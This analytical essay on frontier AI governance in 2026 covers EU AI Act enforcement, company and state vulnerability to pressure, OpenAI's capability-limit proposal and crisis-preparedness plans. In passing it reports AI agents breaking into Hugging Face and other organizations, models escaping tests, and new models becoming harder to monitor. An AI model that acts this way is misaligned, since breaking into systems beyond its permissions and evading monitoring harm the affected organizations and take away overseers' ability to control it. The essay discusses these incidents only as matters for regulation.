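The EU's AI Act is the most demanding law that American frontier developers face. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, though open models are exempt from some of these requirements.

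Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that regulators expect a company that has not signed to meet the duties in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

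The safety and security chapter is very close to the Seoul commitments. Each company still chooses its own limit on risk, but a regulator can now demand the evidence.

That regulator, the Commission's AI Office, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also punish a company just for refusing a request for information.

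A fine would hurt less than exclusion from the European market. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion. That is small next to the $895 billion it has promised to spend, but with commitments that large, it could hardly afford to lose its European customers.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Office used its powers quickly. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received requests. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

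In October the EU AI Office took up two sets of break-ins from that summer. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had broken into three other organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the limits of the EU's AI law. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

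*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to models a company places on the European market, and a model can escape from a test before anyone sells it. A narrow reading would give the EU little authority over the stage when some of the most dangerous accidents may happen.

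By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not fined a frontier developer under the Act.

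The office has few people to check what it receives. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk summarizes an open letter, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, which points out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

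Enforcement has also looked timid to some Europeans. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes a Commission official who wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. It also quotes a small-business alliance that described Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in as silence. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. Three and a half months from the first questions to a possible investigation is not slow for a new regulator, but OpenAI and Anthropic can each release several models in that time.

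### American resistance

The US government makes it harder for the EU to put pressure on American companies. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December the EU fined X €120 million under its platform law, and the US then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. The Commission has to expect a similar response if it fines OpenAI.

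So far the EU has kept its rules for frontier models and delayed others. A package of amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 or later. European companies also lobbied for a delay, so American pressure does not fully explain it.

In the revised spiral model, a company's material vulnerability depends on its own resources, but an American AI developer also benefits from its government's resources. This protection may be uneven, since the administration has punished Anthropic, though the administration could still object on principle to a European fine on any American company.

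### Consumer brands, suppliers and Chinese developers

OpenAI depends heavily on ChatGPT users who can switch to another product, so shaming quickly affects its revenue. Anthropic has fewer such customers, but it has presented itself as the careful developer. A broken safety promise would hurt its reputation more than Meta's, because Meta promised less and earns most of its money from advertising. Shell was similarly vulnerable after 1997, when campaigners could start quoting its own principles against it.

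Investors can put pressure on private companies too, because a company like OpenAI must keep persuading them to cover its losses. But a listed company has to disclose more, and public shareholders can sell their shares as soon as they dislike a disclosure.

Chinese developers are much less exposed to Western customers and campaigners. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a boycott would do it little harm. Alibaba does have foreign shareholders and cloud customers, and Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gives outside investors some influence over them. But all four companies have more to fear from the Chinese government than from customers, investors or campaigners.

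### A proposal to limit capability

Some developers now propose norms, as Shell did. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

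A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten.

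Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text. But a better perplexity score than people get doesn't necessarily make a model smarter than them. Language models were better than humans at guessing the next word years ago, when they were still worse at most jobs.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into networks without improving its ability to predict text, so a company could stay under the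 limit and still build a dangerous model.

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's law covers models above that number, so some of the strongest Claude models may fall outside it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and should cover more of them.

### Tactical concession or future obligation?

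There are good reasons to be suspicious of OpenAI's proposal. It depends on other developers agreeing, so OpenAI can support it without stopping anything. It also came seven weeks after the dismissals, while the Commission was examining OpenAI's conduct, though the timing is weak evidence of motive.

A limit could also suit OpenAI commercially. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, well below Anthropic's. A company falling behind has less to lose if everyone slows down. Anthropic has an interest too, because a leader has little reason to accept a measure its rival designed. Kaplan's objections may still be correct, and they are specific enough for other researchers to check.

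Brockman's politics strengthen the parallel with Shell. He has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws and campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier law. His support may reflect a reasonable preference for a single national rule, but Shell also supported self-imposed norms while resisting those that others could enforce. Anthropic has been more willing to accept enforcement. It endorsed California's law in 2025 and gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

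The case for taking such proposals seriously is that earlier ones began as voluntary policies and became duties. Anthropic published its first safety framework voluntarily in 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed. At Seoul, the companies all promised to have one. The EU's code and California's law then turned that promise into a duty, and companies that already had frameworks could not credibly tell legislators that writing one was impossible.

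But the laws let companies choose their own thresholds, and several companies have since weakened their frameworks. Their voluntary promises committed them to procedures much more than to restraint.

For now, OpenAI's proposal is best read as a tactical concession, but it is still useful because critics can ask OpenAI to publish its own perplexity figures, name the first limit and support a law that would enforce it. The proposal will have become a commitment if OpenAI does these things before it reaches that limit, but suspicion of it will look justified if OpenAI objects to a law built on its own idea.

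### Rating the companies

The ratings below cover pressure from customers, staff, investors, courts and foreign regulators. They exclude pressure from a developer's own national government, which can influence any of these companies more than those groups can.

| Developer | Material vulnerability | Social vulnerability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mid-level | High | Users can switch easily, and it needs investors' money |
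| Anthropic | Mid-level | High | Its reputation rests on safety, and it has huge spending commitments |
| Google DeepMind | Low | Mid-level | Its parent company has other profits, but a brand to protect |
| Meta | Low | Low | Its founder controls the votes, and it has promised less |
| xAI | Mid-level | Low | Foreign bans have moved it more than criticism has |
| Chinese developers of open models | Low | Low abroad, mid-level among scientists | Foreigners can block an app but cannot recall the weights |

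American developers as a group rate mid-level on both kinds of vulnerability, so they are easier to move than the US government is when the pressure comes from abroad. Their vulnerability depends on what critics ask for. OpenAI rewrote a contract clause and gave up a staff agreement within days or weeks, because neither change slowed its research. Developers' vulnerability is low when critics ask them to delay a more capable model, because the investors and many of the customers who could punish them want that model released.

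## Which kinds of pressure fit these conditions?

Much depends on whether the US and Chinese governments would keep their own promises, because a government could compel a developer to delay a model. The two grids in the 2013 book can give a rough estimate of this, but only for one promise at a time, because a country may be well placed to keep an easy promise but not a hard one.

Suppose each government promised that its developers would report serious incidents and hand over new models before release, and that it would stop them from releasing any model with intolerable risks. Neither government has made that last promise, so the ratings only estimate how likely each would be to keep its word if it did.

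### The United States and China in the grids

The ability grid bases its rating on two conditions, state capacity and how centralized implementation is. For reporting, the US counts as a consolidated state because American officials know who the developers are and would notice a missed deadline. But private companies have to do the reporting, so implementation is decentralized and the rating is mid-level. To halt a dangerous model, officials also have to recognize one, and they have too few testers. If that shortage counts as limited statehood, both conditions are unfavourable and the rating is low.

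China scores better on ability. Developers already need official clearance for public chatbots, so both conditions favour reporting and its rating is high. That rating is a little generous, because China's rules exempt models used only within a company. It is unclear how well Chinese regulators can judge a model, so it is safer to assume that their capacity to halt one is limited, which lowers the rating for halting to medium.

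The willingness grid classifies states by regime type and vulnerability. The US is a democracy that has little to fear from foreign critics, while China is an autocracy that cares somewhat about its reputation. Each has one favourable condition, regime type for the US and vulnerability for China, so both are at the middle level of willingness.

The book doesn't say how to combine the grids, so the table below uses the lower of the two scores as the overall rating. It then reverses the most disputed judgement in each row.

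| Promise | Ability | Willingness | Overall | Disputed judgement | Overall if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, reporting | Mid-level | Mid-level | Mid-level | Democracy helps, even though Congress has given courts no AI safety law | Low |
| US, halting | Low | Mid-level | Low | Officials have too few testers to judge a model | Mid-level |
| China, reporting | High | Mid-level | Mid-level | Autocracy makes compliance less likely | High |
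| China, halting | Mid-level | Mid-level | Mid-level | China cares enough about its reputation to count as vulnerable | Low |

No other single reversal would raise a rating to high. China's autocracy may not count against reporting, because the Communist Party would benefit from hearing about AI accidents early. The police reprimand of Li Wenliang in Wuhan is a good reason to doubt this, since a warning has to get past local officials before it can help the party's leaders.

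The ratings for halting are probably too high for both countries because the grids omit the effect of a rival. Neither government is likely to hold back its own developers for long without some assurance about the other's.

### Companies without a regime type

For companies, the remaining conditions are vulnerability to pressure and how firmly leaders control the organization and its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have the most favourable combination, because they need their reputations and can withdraw a closed model. Google DeepMind has similar control, but losing customers would hurt its parent company less. The leaders of Meta and xAI control their organizations just as firmly, but criticism influences them less. Chinese developers of open models have the least favourable combination, except when the pressure comes from their own government.

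The record only partly supports this. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their promises to Joe Biden's White House. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored highest, but Apple came last, even though it has one of the world's most valuable brands and keeps tight control of its products. Apple had signed only a few months before the scoring period ended, and it publishes little. Anthropic, despite its high score, loosened its framework considerably in a single revision. A valuable reputation seems to encourage companies to show that they are keeping their promises, but it does less to stop them from rewriting those promises.

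### What the theory expects of each mechanism

Risse and Börzel link their four mechanisms to the scope conditions. The table applies their expectations to frontier AI.

| Mechanism | United States | China | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Domestic courts should work well; foreign force is unrealistic | Courts should do little; foreign force is unrealistic | National law should work well |
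| Incentives | May seem insulting, and weak against a powerful state | Better suited to an autocracy, but weak against a powerful state | Should work if the company needs the money or the market |
| Persuasion and shaming | Should work well in a stable democracy | Should work only where its standing is at stake | Should work on companies that need a good reputation |
| Capacity-building | Should help officials judge models | Should help if regulators lack the skills | Should help companies that would comply but don't know how |

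Coercion has the best record against companies, as the American export controls on Anthropic and China's chatbot rules show. But a government has to want to coerce its developers, and the current US administration prefers a voluntary accord.

There is less evidence on incentives. The US and China have used chips and rare earths against each other, but not to obtain safer AI. Companies are a more promising target. In *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, Tewari and Hickok (2026) report that governance specialists at a meeting recommended that large institutional buyers set procurement requirements. For example, a hospital group could refuse to buy any model that an independent auditor had not examined, even if no law required an audit. However, a buyer can also demand less safety, as the US Defense Department did with Anthropic.

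### When a fine becomes a price

Rewarding or punishing an actor can also weaken its other reasons to comply. The law professors Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks argue this in "Social mechanisms to promote international human rights", their chapter of the 2013 book. A government may respect a norm because it thinks the norm is right, or because governments it admires respect it. Once somebody attaches a reward or penalty, the government may start to see compliance as a transaction and stop complying when the incentive no longer makes it worthwhile. Psychologists and economists call this crowding out.

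The best-known evidence comes from a twenty-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. Six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, about three dollars, for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled at those centres, apparently because parents who had felt guilty now felt they were paying for a service. When the centres dropped the fine, the parents kept coming late.

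The study suggests how a penalty for developers could go wrong, although governments differ from parents and a small fine is a poor guide to a large one. If a company can pay a modest fine and release its model anyway, its managers may decide that they have bought the right to do so. Safety staff who used to appeal to duty would then have to argue about cost. The EU's power to restrict a model's access to the market carries less of this risk, because a company cannot simply pay to continue.

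Crowding out also requires an existing moral motive. A company that has promised very little has less of that motive to lose, so fines suit it better than they suit a company whose employees joined because they cared about safety. If the US offered China chips in return for testing, China might stop testing when the chips stopped coming, though temporary testing might still be better than none.

### Whose criticism works?

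A government that has accepted a norm should be easier to shame than one that has not. Ann Marie Clark tests this statistically in *The normative context of human rights criticism*, another chapter of the 2013 book. She compares countries over time by whether the UN had criticized them, whether they had ratified the convention against torture, and how they treated people afterwards. She found that UN criticism led to better conduct among governments that had ratified the convention.

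The governments that ratified may have been more willing to improve anyway, which is hard to rule out statistically. An average across many countries may also be a poor guide to the two strongest, China and the US. Both had ratified the convention, yet China blocked UN resolutions against itself and the US kept Guantánamo open. The finding is still a reason to seek signatures on fairly weak AI texts, since critics can quote them later.

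The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that governments often criticize their rivals because they risk little by doing so and it pleases audiences at home. But a leader who gives in to a rival looks weak, so the criticism can make compliance less likely. Criticism from a friend is more persuasive because the friend is risking a valuable relationship, but that risk also tends to keep friends quiet.

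Terman and Erik Voeten found this pattern in the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on one another's human rights records. Governments criticized their strategic partners less harshly, but they were also more willing to accept recommendations from them. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, so the study is better evidence about commitment than about compliance.

Research on China supports this. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist who studies Chinese reactions to foreign pressure, has shown that the party's media publicize some foreign criticism, especially from the US, because it can rally citizens behind the government. An American official who accuses a Chinese developer of recklessness may therefore help the developer at home. A developing country that uses Chinese models could make the same accusation with less risk of helping the developer, if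 it were willing to offend a supplier. Similarly, the US administration would find it harder to dismiss criticism from Britain or Japan than from China.

### Skills that nobody has yet

Capacity-building is the least controversial mechanism because it involves no accusation. Britain is offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, and its latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Tewari and Hickok describe an uneven need for such help, with many regions lacking evaluation standards and suitable hardware, and many Pacific island countries still without a data protection framework.

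But even the best-equipped testers cannot yet teach others how to guarantee that a frontier model is safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Training more officials would help the US with reporting and basic tests, but much less with a decision to halt a model, which also depends on research.

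### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use his country's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
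- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on incidents is the most practical because it calls for a specific act, and the US and China are already discussing a channel of their own. The guardrail on public confidence hardly obliges anyone to do anything. The AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December. These will show whether the promises are precise enough for people to tell when one has been broken.

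Burnham's plan for a global AI deal relies on social vulnerability, since Britain cannot force larger powers to sign. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. Terman's work suggests that Britain has a different advantage, because it can criticize the US as a friend. It may not do so, since it also wants American investment. Being a close American ally will also make it harder for Britain to persuade China.

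The strongest objection is that the compact needs both the US and China, as Krasodomski (2026) acknowledges in *How the UK should push for safer AI*. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither is likely to accept enforceable terms. The US has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The guardrail on independent experts is therefore the one most likely to stop an agreement. Negotiators could let each country's own institute examine its developers with shared tests and exchange the results, but each side would then have to trust the other's institute.

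Britain's case is weaker because Burnham is asking other countries to accept principles that he has not yet made binding at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation, despite pressure from parliament. A law that required some sacrifice from Britain would make its diplomacy more credible. Burnham could reply that a British law would barely reach most frontier developers because they are abroad, though Google DeepMind is in London.

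If the G20 fails to agree, a smaller group could go ahead. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly recognize the need to cooperate, and Global Partners Digital names the G7, the OECD and the next AI summit, in Switzerland, as possible venues. The group could make access to its members' markets depend on incident reports, which would add some material pressure. But Wilkinson and colleagues point out that these countries fear losing access to frontier models, and so have become less keen on strict rules.

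### Campaigns at home

Domestic campaigns in the US depend on regime type because they need elections, courts and a free press. They also use the companies' vulnerability to pressure from customers and staff. The most ambitious campaigns try to change a third condition, centralization, by getting legislatures to turn a company's promise into a legal duty.

Beth Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) gives some reason for caution, because Simmons found that human rights treaties improved conduct most in countries between stable democracy and stable autocracy. Citizens of a stable democracy usually have most of the rights already, while citizens of a stable autocracy have little room to demand them. China fits the second description. The US is a stable democracy, but Congress has not passed the AI protections that campaigners want, so they have both a reason and the room to organize.

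So far, campaigns have done better with state legislatures and individual companies than with Congress. Employees at other technology companies sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department. Global Partners Digital treats this as evidence that people can challenge the idea that rapid deployment is inevitable, and recommends combining movement-building with a few clear demands. Allies could include parents worried about chatbots and residents who oppose data centres. A broader campaign is harder for politicians to ignore, but they may satisfy its supporters with a child safety law and not regulate frontier models.

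The most serious objection is that a victory would bind only American developers. Chinese citizens cannot run a matching campaign, so opponents will say that a strict law would give China the lead. That argument matters mainly if the law imposes a duty to halt.

A legislature could pass a halting rule that takes effect only once China adopts a comparable one, but such a rule might never take effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear test explosions could enter into force only after 44 named states ratified it, and by 2025 it still had not, partly because neither the US nor China had ratified it. Yet both had stopped their test explosions by the end of 1996. They had other reasons to stop, including the data they had already collected, so the case offers only modest hope that an unfinished agreement can restrain rivals.

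### Rules for after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House in March 2026, don't expect the present conditions to produce a binding agreement. They argue that rapid progress may come only after an AI crisis has made inaction too costly, because a crisis shortens decisions and weakens those who would veto them. Governments should therefore prepare now. The proposals include:

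- draft treaties, with red lines already in them, that governments can adopt quickly
- a formal crisis role for AI safety institutes, with triggers set in advance and democratic oversight
- technical means of shutting down or repairing a model
- private channels between rival governments and between their experts

The strategy is to use the time before a crisis to make governments better able to coordinate, on the assumption that the crisis itself will make them more willing. Chernobyl is the best precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. They moved so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the 2007–08 financial crisis, which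 led to the Financial Stability Board and new capital rules for banks. They count Covid-19 as a warning, because governments failed to coordinate even in such an enormous crisis.

The events of 2026 suggest a fairly serious incident isn't enough. The Hugging Face break-in led to questions from the EU, but Congress passed no law. In November a cyberattack hit Britain's work and pensions ministry, and Burnham said it was apparently AI-assisted. He ordered a review of cyber defences across government, which was sensible but placed no new duty on developers.

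The hardest objection to answer is that an incident large enough to change governments' minds might also be too large to recover from. If AI systems escaped human control or helped someone release an engineered pathogen, a treaty prepared in advance might be of little use. A crisis could also make a government more secretive, or lead it to blame a rival and speed up its own programme. These are good reasons not to rely on this strategy alone, though most of the preparation would be useful even without a crisis. For example, a private channel between Washington and Beijing could stop a small accident from escalating.

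### Changing the conditions

The scope conditions describe an actor's situation at one time, and governments can change some of them. The US government did this after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 and investors learned that its accounts had hidden huge debts. Within eight months, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which centralized responsibility by making chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. The Act also created a public board to inspect auditors, required an independent committee of each company's directors to hire them, and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audited.

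A similar law for frontier developers could require a named executive to certify the safety case for each release. It could also take the choice of auditor away from management, which the White House accord does not do. Auditors would gain experience with each model they examined, and the government could hire some of them, so the law would also slowly build capacity. But auditing has limits even where the rules are old and clear. Lehman Brothers' auditors gave it a clean opinion months before it went bankrupt in 2008, and there are no comparable standards yet for judging whether a model is dangerous.

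Social vulnerability can change faster. Governments can make one another more socially vulnerable by requiring incident reports from members of a group that others want to join. The group would have to offer something valuable, such as shared test results or early warning of attacks, or countries would stay out.

AI policy will not change regime type or great-power status. The lack of trust between the US and China might change if each could check the other's developers without learning their secrets. Tewari and Hickok report proposals for a neutral research body, modelled on international scientific institutions, that would work across political divides to develop ways of doing this. The specialists who discussed the idea acknowledged that such a body would be hard to create under current conditions.
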